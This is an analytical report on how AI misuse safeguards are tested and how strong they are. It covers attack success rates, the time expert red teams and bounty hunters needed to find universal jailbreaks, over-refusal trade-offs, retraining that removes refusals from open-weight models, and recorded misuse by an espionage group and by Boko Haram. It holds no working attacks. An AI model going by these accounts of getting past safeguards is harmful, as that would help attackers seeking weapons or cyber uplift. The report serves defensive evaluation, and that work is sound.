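iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker did find chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. The size of the effect depends on how closely failures are linked, so the calculated columns are only a rough guide.

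Suppose half of all attackers are unskilled and get past the safeguard on 0.1% of attempts, while the rest succeed on 1.9%. The average success rate is still 1%. After 100 attempts each, about 10% of the unskilled attackers and 85% of the skilled ones have succeeded at least once, or 47% overall. The overall figure is lower than the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, but the skilled attackers' chance is much higher than 63%.

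An attacker can need far fewer attempts when a technique that works on one request also works on others. For example, a project might need 100 answers, with an average success rate of 1% across techniques. If every attempt is independent, the attacker needs about 10,000 attempts. If instead one technique in 100 works on every request, the attacker needs about 100 attempts to find it and roughly another 100 to ask the questions, which is one-fiftieth as many in total.

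Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 suggests that real successes are highly concentrated among a minority of attackers. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and that 2.8% of these got past a model's safeguards. If every message had the same independent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Participants sent more than 1,200 each on average, yet only 26% ever succeeded, and those who did averaged 133 successes. Some of those who never succeeded may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill and the reuse of working attacks probably explain much of the concentration.

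Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI companies, which could create a conflict of interest. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full control over what it publishes.

### Why an average success rate is a poor input to a risk model

Many safeguard tests summarise their results as one average attack success rate. Modelling risk requires estimating whether a particular kind of attacker can get the answers needed to cause a particular harm, and the average leaves out much of what determines that.

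Which model looks safer can depend on whether attackers send one message or several. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 models. When testers could adapt over several messages instead of sending one, their success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, from low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Claude models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but had the lowest attack success rate, about 8%, in longer conversations.

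A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. Turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its 88% attack success rate in longer conversations, so a rate reported with only the model's name may not apply to the settings an attacker would use.

Averages also mix requests of very different severity. Suppose a test has 90 minor requests and ten severe ones. One model answers nine of the minor requests and none of the severe ones, for a success rate of 9%. Another answers one minor request and three severe ones, for a rate of 4%. The second model looks safer but is almost certainly more dangerous. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of national-security safeguards, has this problem because its overall risk score averages results across requests about weapons, terrorism and financial crime.

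The leaderboard reports its five domains separately, which helps, but it does not grade severity within them. Timm and colleagues chose requests that were clearly malicious rather than those that would cause the most harm, arguing that safeguards may recognise extreme requests more easily and that attackers could benefit from less extreme help. This is a sensible way to test whether safeguards recognise misuse, but it means that two universal jailbreaks can count equally even if one gives access to help that is far more dangerous.

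The testers also did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the most weight to how much capability the attacker gains.

Account bans lower the risk in a way that a success rate does not measure. If 1% of attempts succeed and the developer bans an account after ten attempts, the user has about a 10% chance of getting an answer before the ban. On average, they would need ten or eleven accounts to get one answer.

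Banning users protects much less if the model has already answered them. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges, but the users already had the answers.

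A battery would be more useful to a risk model if testers reported results for severe requests separately and recorded how success grows with the number of attempts and how many attempts the developer's monitoring flags before the first success. Testers could then estimate how long the attacker's account would last and how long the attacker would need to succeed, which the uplift model uses. Hours of work by human red teams can cover some of what fixed attacks miss.

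### The cost of refusing harmless requests

The leaderboard and Gray Swan's two weapons benchmarks measure only how well safeguards hold up against harmful requests. A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score in that domain, but biology researchers could not use it. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all of the leaderboard's unmodified harmful requests before the model began to answer, but that result does not show how many harmless requests they would also have blocked.

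Fortress measures both sides. Its public set pairs each of 500 adversarial requests with a harmless one on a similar subject, such as the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. Scale AI gives each model a risk score based on how much of the harmful content appears in its answers, and an over-refusal score, which is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Its published pairs of scores are for older models:

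| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, the model with the lower risk score refuses far more harmless requests, which is the expected trade-off. But Claude 3.5 Haiku has a higher risk score than Claude 4 Opus and also refuses more harmless requests, so a high refusal rate is not evidence of strong protection. Some developers could therefore reduce risk while serving legitimate users better.

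More recent evidence comes from BioTIER, a set of 542 biology requests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless requests in October 2026, but 57% in early November. A developer can change its safeguards after release without changing the model's name, so a score from July may not describe the product people use in December. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly.

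Refusals can hinder public-health work. According to Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse many biology questions because drug developers and public-health workers rely on the models.

The trade-off is difficult because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are malicious. A stricter classifier setting catches 99 of the malicious questions instead of 95, but blocks 5% of harmless questions instead of 1%. The developer stops four more malicious questions and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if one of the four could lead to an epidemic, but it wouldn't be if all four asked for facts found in any textbook.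 The developer can block fewer harmless questions by applying the strict setting only to the most dangerous subjects, or by giving verified researchers wider access.

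## Tests by expert red teams and bounty hunters

A skilled red team keeps inventing new attacks and adapting them to the safeguards' responses for as long as its funding lasts, whereas a test using known attacks ends when the list runs out. The main result is how much time or money the team spent before it found a universal jailbreak or, if it found none, how long it searched.

An expert red team can find weaknesses that a prepared set of attacks misses. None of the 1,500 attacks that Timm and colleagues prepared was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours.

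### From search time to evasion cost

The uplift model needs the time an attacker spends to get a given number of answers. If $H$ is the time to find a universal jailbreak and $h$ is the extra time that each question then takes, the evasion cost of $r$ answers is:

$$E(r) = H + rh$$

Suppose an attacker finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours and then needs five minutes to use it on each question. Evading the safeguards for a project that requires 100 answers would take about 15 hours. If each question needed its own seven-hour search, it would take more than 700 hours. If the developer detected and blocked the jailbreak after every ten answers, and each replacement took another seven hours to find, it would take about 78 hours.

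A success rate per request gives none of these figures, because it leaves out the work of developing the technique. A red team measures $H$ directly and can estimate $h$ by timing a few questions.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks for the same reason. It expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and using a separate jailbreak for each would also worsen the model's work.

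### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early test of this kind. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's researchers used a model without refusal training to write examples of both, then varied the examples using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier scores the text as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training examples.

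To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Payment rose with the number of questions they got answered, up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

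Nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required a similar level of detail, the best attempt answered six. An error in the surrounding software made one report look like a universal jailbreak by letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A real attacker could have used the same error, so a red team needs to attack the whole product and not only the classifier.

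Participants searched for 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, they would be unlikely to find one more often than once in about 1,600 hours. If only a tenth of the hours came from people with a realistic chance, that limit would be once in about 160 hours. The result also depends on the definition of success. An attack that answered eight of the ten questions at half detail would have counted as a failure, although eight answers might be enough for some projects.

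The prototype also refused far more requests than a commercial product could. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons and tested it on automated attacks that it had not seen in training:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts refused without classifiers | 14% |
| Jailbreak attempts refused with classifiers | Over 95% |
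| Increase in refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% |

An increase of 0.38 percentage points means about 3,800 more refusals per million requests. Anthropic measured this increase on the later version, which faced only automated attacks. The strict prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people, but that doesn't show that the later version would.

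Anthropic has since worked on cheaper classifiers for commercial use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) adds probes and a two-stage system. The testers who attacked various versions of the system this time included two government bodies, AISI and the US institute CAISI, along with HackerOne participants and FAR.AI.

### The UK institute's findings

AISI's own experts have tested the safeguards of several companies, which makes its results easier to compare than those from developers' separate programmes. In December 2025, it published its findings from two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

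UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that unlocked answers to biological misuse requests. On the later one, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. UK AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection at several companies, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

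Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and biology is one of the most heavily defended domains. Seven hours is a modest obstacle for someone willing to spend months on a weapon. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. If a novice needed 20 times as long, the search would take 140 hours, or about 18 eight-hour days. In the earlier invented example, where attackers persist for 50 days on average, about 30% of those who would otherwise finish would give up because of that delay. Account bans and repairs would have to provide the rest of the protection.

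The improvement was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Testers got past the safeguards on open-weight models quickly. Within a single model, jailbreaks for biological misuse often took much longer to develop than jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. UK AISI suggests that protection varies between domains because developers build some monitoring for only one kind of misuse, and because a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without obstructing honest users.

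More capable models did not resist attacks better. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a standard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. How much the developer invested in defences seemed to matter much more. A new model can even be easier to attack than the old one if the developer doesn't also improve the monitoring.

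UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI adds that getting a model to comply does not show that a novice could use the answer.

### Cyber safeguards in 2026

AISI's tests of OpenAI's 2026 models suggest that cyber safeguards remained much easier to defeat than the best biological ones. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model works through many steps with tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify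 how well the final version worked.

OpenAI prepared more thoroughly for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of actions.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
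|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards OpenAI had at first | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The model kept almost all of its ability when jailbroken, which supports Zhu and colleagues' warning against relying on jailbreaks to weaken a model. Blocking provided nearly all the protection. The 10% figure is more useful than a refusal rate because it measures the share of long tasks that an attacker could complete with the safeguards running. The 0% figure applies only to this jailbreak.

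AISI's experts kept finding more jailbreaks. Some of their universal jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and its scores on public hacking benchmarks did not appear to drop. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This is compatible with AISI's result, because safeguards can stop much ordinary abuse and still fail within hours against a specialist. The tenfold figure is therefore better evidence of how well the safeguards work against common criminals than against well-resourced ones.

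OpenAI's own tests of its monitoring point to the same gap between biology and cyber. On sets of difficult examples, the monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biological activity and 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity. It missed nearly four times as large a share in cyber, though the comparison is rough because the sets differ. The cyber rules are harder to apply because OpenAI lets ordinary users debug software and look for flaws in code but tries to block large-scale searches for vulnerabilities.

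OpenAI's system card for the GPT-6 family reports that 97.3% of jailbreak attempts in high-risk biology fail against GPT-6 Astra, up from 5.8% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an even larger gain than in cyber. Those rates come from a fixed set of attacks, so they cannot be converted into hours of expert effort. AISI's GPT-5.6 results remain relevant to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna because OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6. Better refusal training may make the newer models slower to jailbreak, but only another adaptive test could show by how much.

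The main results with a measured search time are:

| System | Testers | Domain | Search time | Universal jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 prototype | Bounty participants | Mass-casualty weapons | About 4,720 hours in total | None |
| Earlier system in AISI's comparison | AISI | Biology | 10 minutes | Yes, already public |
| Later system in AISI's comparison | AISI | Biology | Over 7 hours | Yes, new |
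| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Cyber | 6 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Cyber | Often within hours | Yes, in every round |

Anthropic's prototype was not necessarily hundreds of times stronger than the others, because its 4,720 hours are the combined total for a large group of people with mixed ability, while AISI's figures are for specialists. The prototype also refused many requests that a commercial product would have to answer.

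### What makes a red-team test informative

A red team's failure to break safeguards is reassuring only if its members are at least as able as the attackers the developer fears. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to ensure this by hiring four private organisations that already knew its systems from working on earlier launches. They had more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI let them and AISI read the monitoring model's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. It also gave AISI the exact wording of the policy that the monitor applies.

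A real attacker has none of that help, so the hours AISI needed probably understate what an equally skilled outsider would need. The help makes the test more useful for finding weaknesses but less useful for estimating how much effort evasion takes. A developer that wants to do both could give one team full access and another only an ordinary account, then compare their times.

Pay affects how hard people search. Suppose a specialist expects a universal jailbreak to take 300 hours and gives herself a 50% chance of finding one. A $15,000 prize is then worth $25 an hour to her, and she may well prefer other work. Paying for partial success, as Anthropic did, gives participants a reason to continue after they realise they won't get all ten questions answered. A developer that reports an unclaimed prize should therefore also report how many people seriously tried for it.

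The test requests have to resemble what an attacker would need. For biology, OpenAI assumes that a novice would return repeatedly for help with failed laboratory work, so it is less concerned about one answer slipping through than about a steady supply. For cyber, it focuses on attacks on industrial control systems, international banking and widely used software. A jailbreak that produces a short forbidden answer may fail halfway through such an attack, so OpenAI's testers use short examples only to screen jailbreaks, and the company then tries the promising ones on long tasks such as CyberGym.

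A developer knows its own policy best, but if it writes the test requests, as OpenAI did for AISI's test of GPT-5.5, it may overlook the same dangers in them as in its safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every request in that test, so different requests could hardly have made the result worse. The choice of requests matters much more when a developer reports that its safeguards held.

Testing also has to continue after the repairs. Blocking a reported jailbreak shows that the developer can respond, but the protection has improved only if the next jailbreak takes longer to find. OpenAI reports that AISI succeeded in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, but does not report how long each success took. If AISI had needed two hours in the first round and 60 in the last, the safeguards would have become much stronger despite failing every time. Similar times in every round would suggest that the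 repairs had blocked individual attacks but left the underlying weakness in place.

After release, OpenAI continuously runs automated searches and has a team to respond to new jailbreaks. AISI's work with OpenAI on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 was also ongoing and not tied to a particular launch. AISI recommends that developers use repeated evaluation or a bounty programme to monitor risk over time.

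### Skilled testers and a large public

Tests by experts overstate the danger from a single novice, who would nearly always take longer because experts know which approaches have worked before and recognise a partial success. These tests can still understate the danger from the public as a whole, because millions of people use a popular model and any one of them could publish a jailbreak for others to use.

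Suppose an expert needs 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak and an amateur needs 4,000. An amateur who tries for ten hours has about a 0.25% chance of finding one, so 5,000 amateurs who each try for ten hours would find about 12 between them. The developer's experts would need 500 hours to find as many, so a red team that stopped after 20 hours without success would give a poor forecast of what happens in the first month after release.

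This calculation is too pessimistic if most amateurs have no chance at all, as the concentration of successes in Gray Swan's contest suggests, but too optimistic if people build on each other's partial successes. The developer can also see and fix jailbreaks that people post openly, but not those that criminals keep to themselves.

The expert behind the ten-minute result in AISI's comparison was fast because someone else had already found the jailbreak and the developer had not blocked it. A novice with a search engine might need little more time to break a system in that state. A developer therefore needs to know how long published jailbreaks keep working, as well as how long new ones take to find. It should test for published ones continually because they take an attacker almost no effort to use.

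### The dispute over secrecy and self-grading

Bounty programmes let a developer recruit some of the public to look for jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Any programmes that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have for reporting security flaws exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

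The dispute over bounty programmes is mostly about their terms. To join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programme covering mass-casualty weapons, a researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. The company that receives a report decides how serious it is, using criteria the researcher cannot see.

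Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous in anybody's hands until the developer blocks it. OpenAI withholds parts of its internal safeguards report because they could help attackers, and keeps some biological threat scenarios private for a similar reason. Sharma and colleagues leave out details of their classifiers to protect the system. Keeping a jailbreak secret after it has been fixed is easier to justify than doing the same for most software flaws, because close variants of the jailbreak often still work. For example, AISI expected that GPT-5.6 had more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had just blocked.

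Google argues instead that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if Google is right about what the fixes require, it would still benefit from knowing which jailbreaks exist.

The critics accept that researchers should keep a jailbreak private while the developer fixes it. They object that the agreements never expire and prevent researchers from revealing that a weakness exists, as well as how to exploit it. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to understate the severity of a successful attack, and nobody outside can check. Fear of lawsuits could strengthen that incentive, since a written record of a known danger might later help someone prove negligence.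 The terms may also drive away skilled testers. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, such as complaints on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, but if skilled testers are staying away, the programmes make safeguards look stronger than they are.

Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, so he has an interest in the outcome as well as direct experience of the problem. He and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide on their own when to make repairs.

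Anthropic has already tried more open terms in a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it set up after the US government suspended access to the model. Anyone can use the programme without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. The programme pays nothing, which probably limits how long people will search.

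Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, let researchers describe their work in general terms once a jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed, and allow reports to governments and other affected companies. Later, an independent body would receive reports, grade them, and publish how many jailbreaks it had confirmed and how long each repair took. Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. The new body would need stricter rules for biological jailbreaks, because even a general description might help an attacker find a variant.

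Developers can now safely publish most of the information that a risk model needs from these programmes. Sharma and colleagues reported how many people they invited, the estimated hours spent, the highest prize, the standard for success and the best result, without describing a working attack. If developers gave the same details for each bounty, outsiders could judge whether an unclaimed prize reflects strong safeguards or a lack of serious attempts.

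## Less guarded models and recorded misuse

Red teaming and tests with known attacks measure how hard it is to misuse one model. An attacker who gives up on that model can try another, so the harm that the first model's safeguards prevent depends on how much less useful the second model is to the attacker.

### What safeguards prevent when attackers can switch

The alternative will often be an open-weight model, because nobody can cut off a user's access to a copy on a private machine. It can also be a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, if the safeguards are weak, as some were in FAR.AI's tests. However, the developer of a closed model can still fix its safeguards.

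The access-factor formula for scenario models can include the alternative. Let $R_{\text{free}}$ be the risk when attackers use the best model they can get without restrictions, $R_{\text{pre}}$ the risk if they all had the closed model without safeguards, and $q$ the share who get past its safeguards:

$$R_{\text{post}} = R_{\text{free}} + q\,(R_{\text{pre}} - R_{\text{free}})$$

Even perfect safeguards, with $q$ at zero, do not reduce $R_{\text{free}}$. Suppose a new closed model without safeguards would lead to 100 successful attacks a year, while the best free model leads to 40. The safeguards stop 80% of attackers, who then use the free model. Free models improve steadily and match the closed model after six months. These numbers are invented, and the table gives attacks as yearly rates.

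| Months after release | Attacks with the free model alone | Attacks with the guarded closed model also available | Attacks the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | 60 | 68 | 32 |
| 4 | 80 | 84 | 16 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A red team would find the safeguards just as strong in month four as on the day of release, but by then they prevent only a third as many attacks. Improving them to cut $q$ from 20% to 10% would prevent six more attacks a year at release, but only two more a year by month four.

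Over the six months, the safeguards prevent about 12 attacks. They would prevent 24 if free models took a year to catch up, and six if they took three months. By the time free models catch up, the developer will probably have released a stronger model that free models can't yet match. Safeguards can therefore keep preventing attacks indefinitely while the total number of attacks keeps rising.

The formula assumes that people lose nothing by switching models, so it slightly understates how useful safeguards are. Someone who has lost a month and several accounts to failed jailbreaks may have given up, and is worse off than someone who started with the free model.

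### How far open-weight models lag

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trail the best closed ones by four months on average. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the gap was eight points. In April 2026, for example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the two April models overlap, so one pair of models is not enough to measure the lag to within a month.

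UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyber tasks, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in July 2026. The most capable open-weight model was then GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as the best closed models of four months before. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. UK AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may be poor at planning over a long task rather than at hacking.

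| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall capability | 3 months |
| Models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The October 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI, which compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on a cyber version of its index. The figure may not mean that the gap has widened again, since Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests. Still, a wider gap would be unsurprising, because UK AISI had cautioned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

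The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that another group, Lyptus Research, found a lag of about 5.7 months using 291 tasks. The overall estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag closer to eight. The post also notes that private benchmarks can overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

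The measured lag also depends on what testers count. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, days before the company planned to release its weights. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, so by that measure the lag was about three months. But Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months before it. In a 41-task test of developing exploits for browser flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest closed models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

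UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so a developer can't use those results to argue that its safeguards against biological misuse will matter for only a few months.

Lower prices make it easier to switch models. At advertised rates, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

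### Safeguards that have to survive a download

DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's requests, but the testers easily got past these refusals. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without harming its general ability. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and, separately, at hacking.

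The biology version scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal test except one, where it scored one point higher. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a leading open-weight model from DeepSeek. It was much worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Training for cyber barely helped, because the model mostly failed by managing time and using tools poorly. Without hints, neither the cyber-trained model nor o3 solved any of the simulated networks.

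OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model was also below this threshold. This inability argument is more demanding than usual because the testers first tried to make the model dangerous. The argument will not carry over to stronger models. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, almost 11 points below Kimi K2.6, which came out eight months later.

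Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that its release would add little to what people could already download. They warn against relying on that comparison alone, because several releases that each add little could together reach a dangerous level. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase would be 63%.

Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data is the main alternative to showing that a model is weak. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all of their data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about harmless facts used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and no worse on unrelated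 subjects.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it with the question. A method that disrupts how a model processes harmful material blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

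Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, provided the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model. Getting the text and the skill may be harder than getting the money, at least for a novice.

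Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict the properties of proteins. This made the models worse at viral tasks and had little effect on others. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 even in the largest model, which had three billion parameters. Recovery took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing in that model as in one a twentieth of its size. If computing needs kept rising that fast, filtering might protect very large models better, but these protein models are too small to support that assumption. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise concludes that attackers may be able to recover filtered abilities in biological models.

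Stronger versions of the method are in development. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out ordinary medical knowledge, as a stand-in for something dangerous, and also actively suppressed it during training. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. A 20-fold increase would raise the cost of a $50 attack to only $1,000.

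Filtering may be more useful for closed models, because outsiders can't freely retrain the weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. A jailbreak of the public version would then expose much less.

### Three cases of recorded misuse

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude, a closed model, mainly gave a skilled group more labour and speed. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on AI hacking, reports that Claude automated 80% to 90% of operations. Claude's refusals did not prevent this, and monitoring caught the group only after it had broken into some systems.

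A state-sponsored group like this one could presumably have run an open-weight model privately with no risk of detection. It chose a monitored American model instead. The group may have been careless, but its choice suggests that it valued the American model's greater capability.

The second case involves much less sophisticated users. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian insurgent group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's factions used chatbots for weapons support, planning, security and post-mission reviews. The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

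According to NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*, foreign trainers had shown senior members how to get past the chatbots' restrictions and arranged paid accounts on several services. One former commander described a unit of 23 people that answered questions for the rest of the group. With this arrangement, few members have to find a jailbreak themselves, and losing an account on one service barely disrupts the group. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the safety filters did not reliably prevent misuse. The reports do not describe any company detecting the group.

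The chatbots' contribution is uncertain. Juelich told Al Jazeera that fighters could describe the materials they had and ask again when something went wrong, which they could not do with a manual. But Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* points out that the study has no platform records or forensic evidence, and that many of its central claims lack independent confirmation. Juelich says the study cannot establish whether AI made the group more effective, only that former members believed it did. Some said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI remained conventional.

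In the third case, ChatGPT users got answers about poisons and biological weapons in 2025 before OpenAI banned the users. The case is good evidence that safeguards failed, but it is poor evidence of uplift because the published account does not show that any of the users tried to make a weapon, or how much of the information they could have found elsewhere.

### Reading the case records

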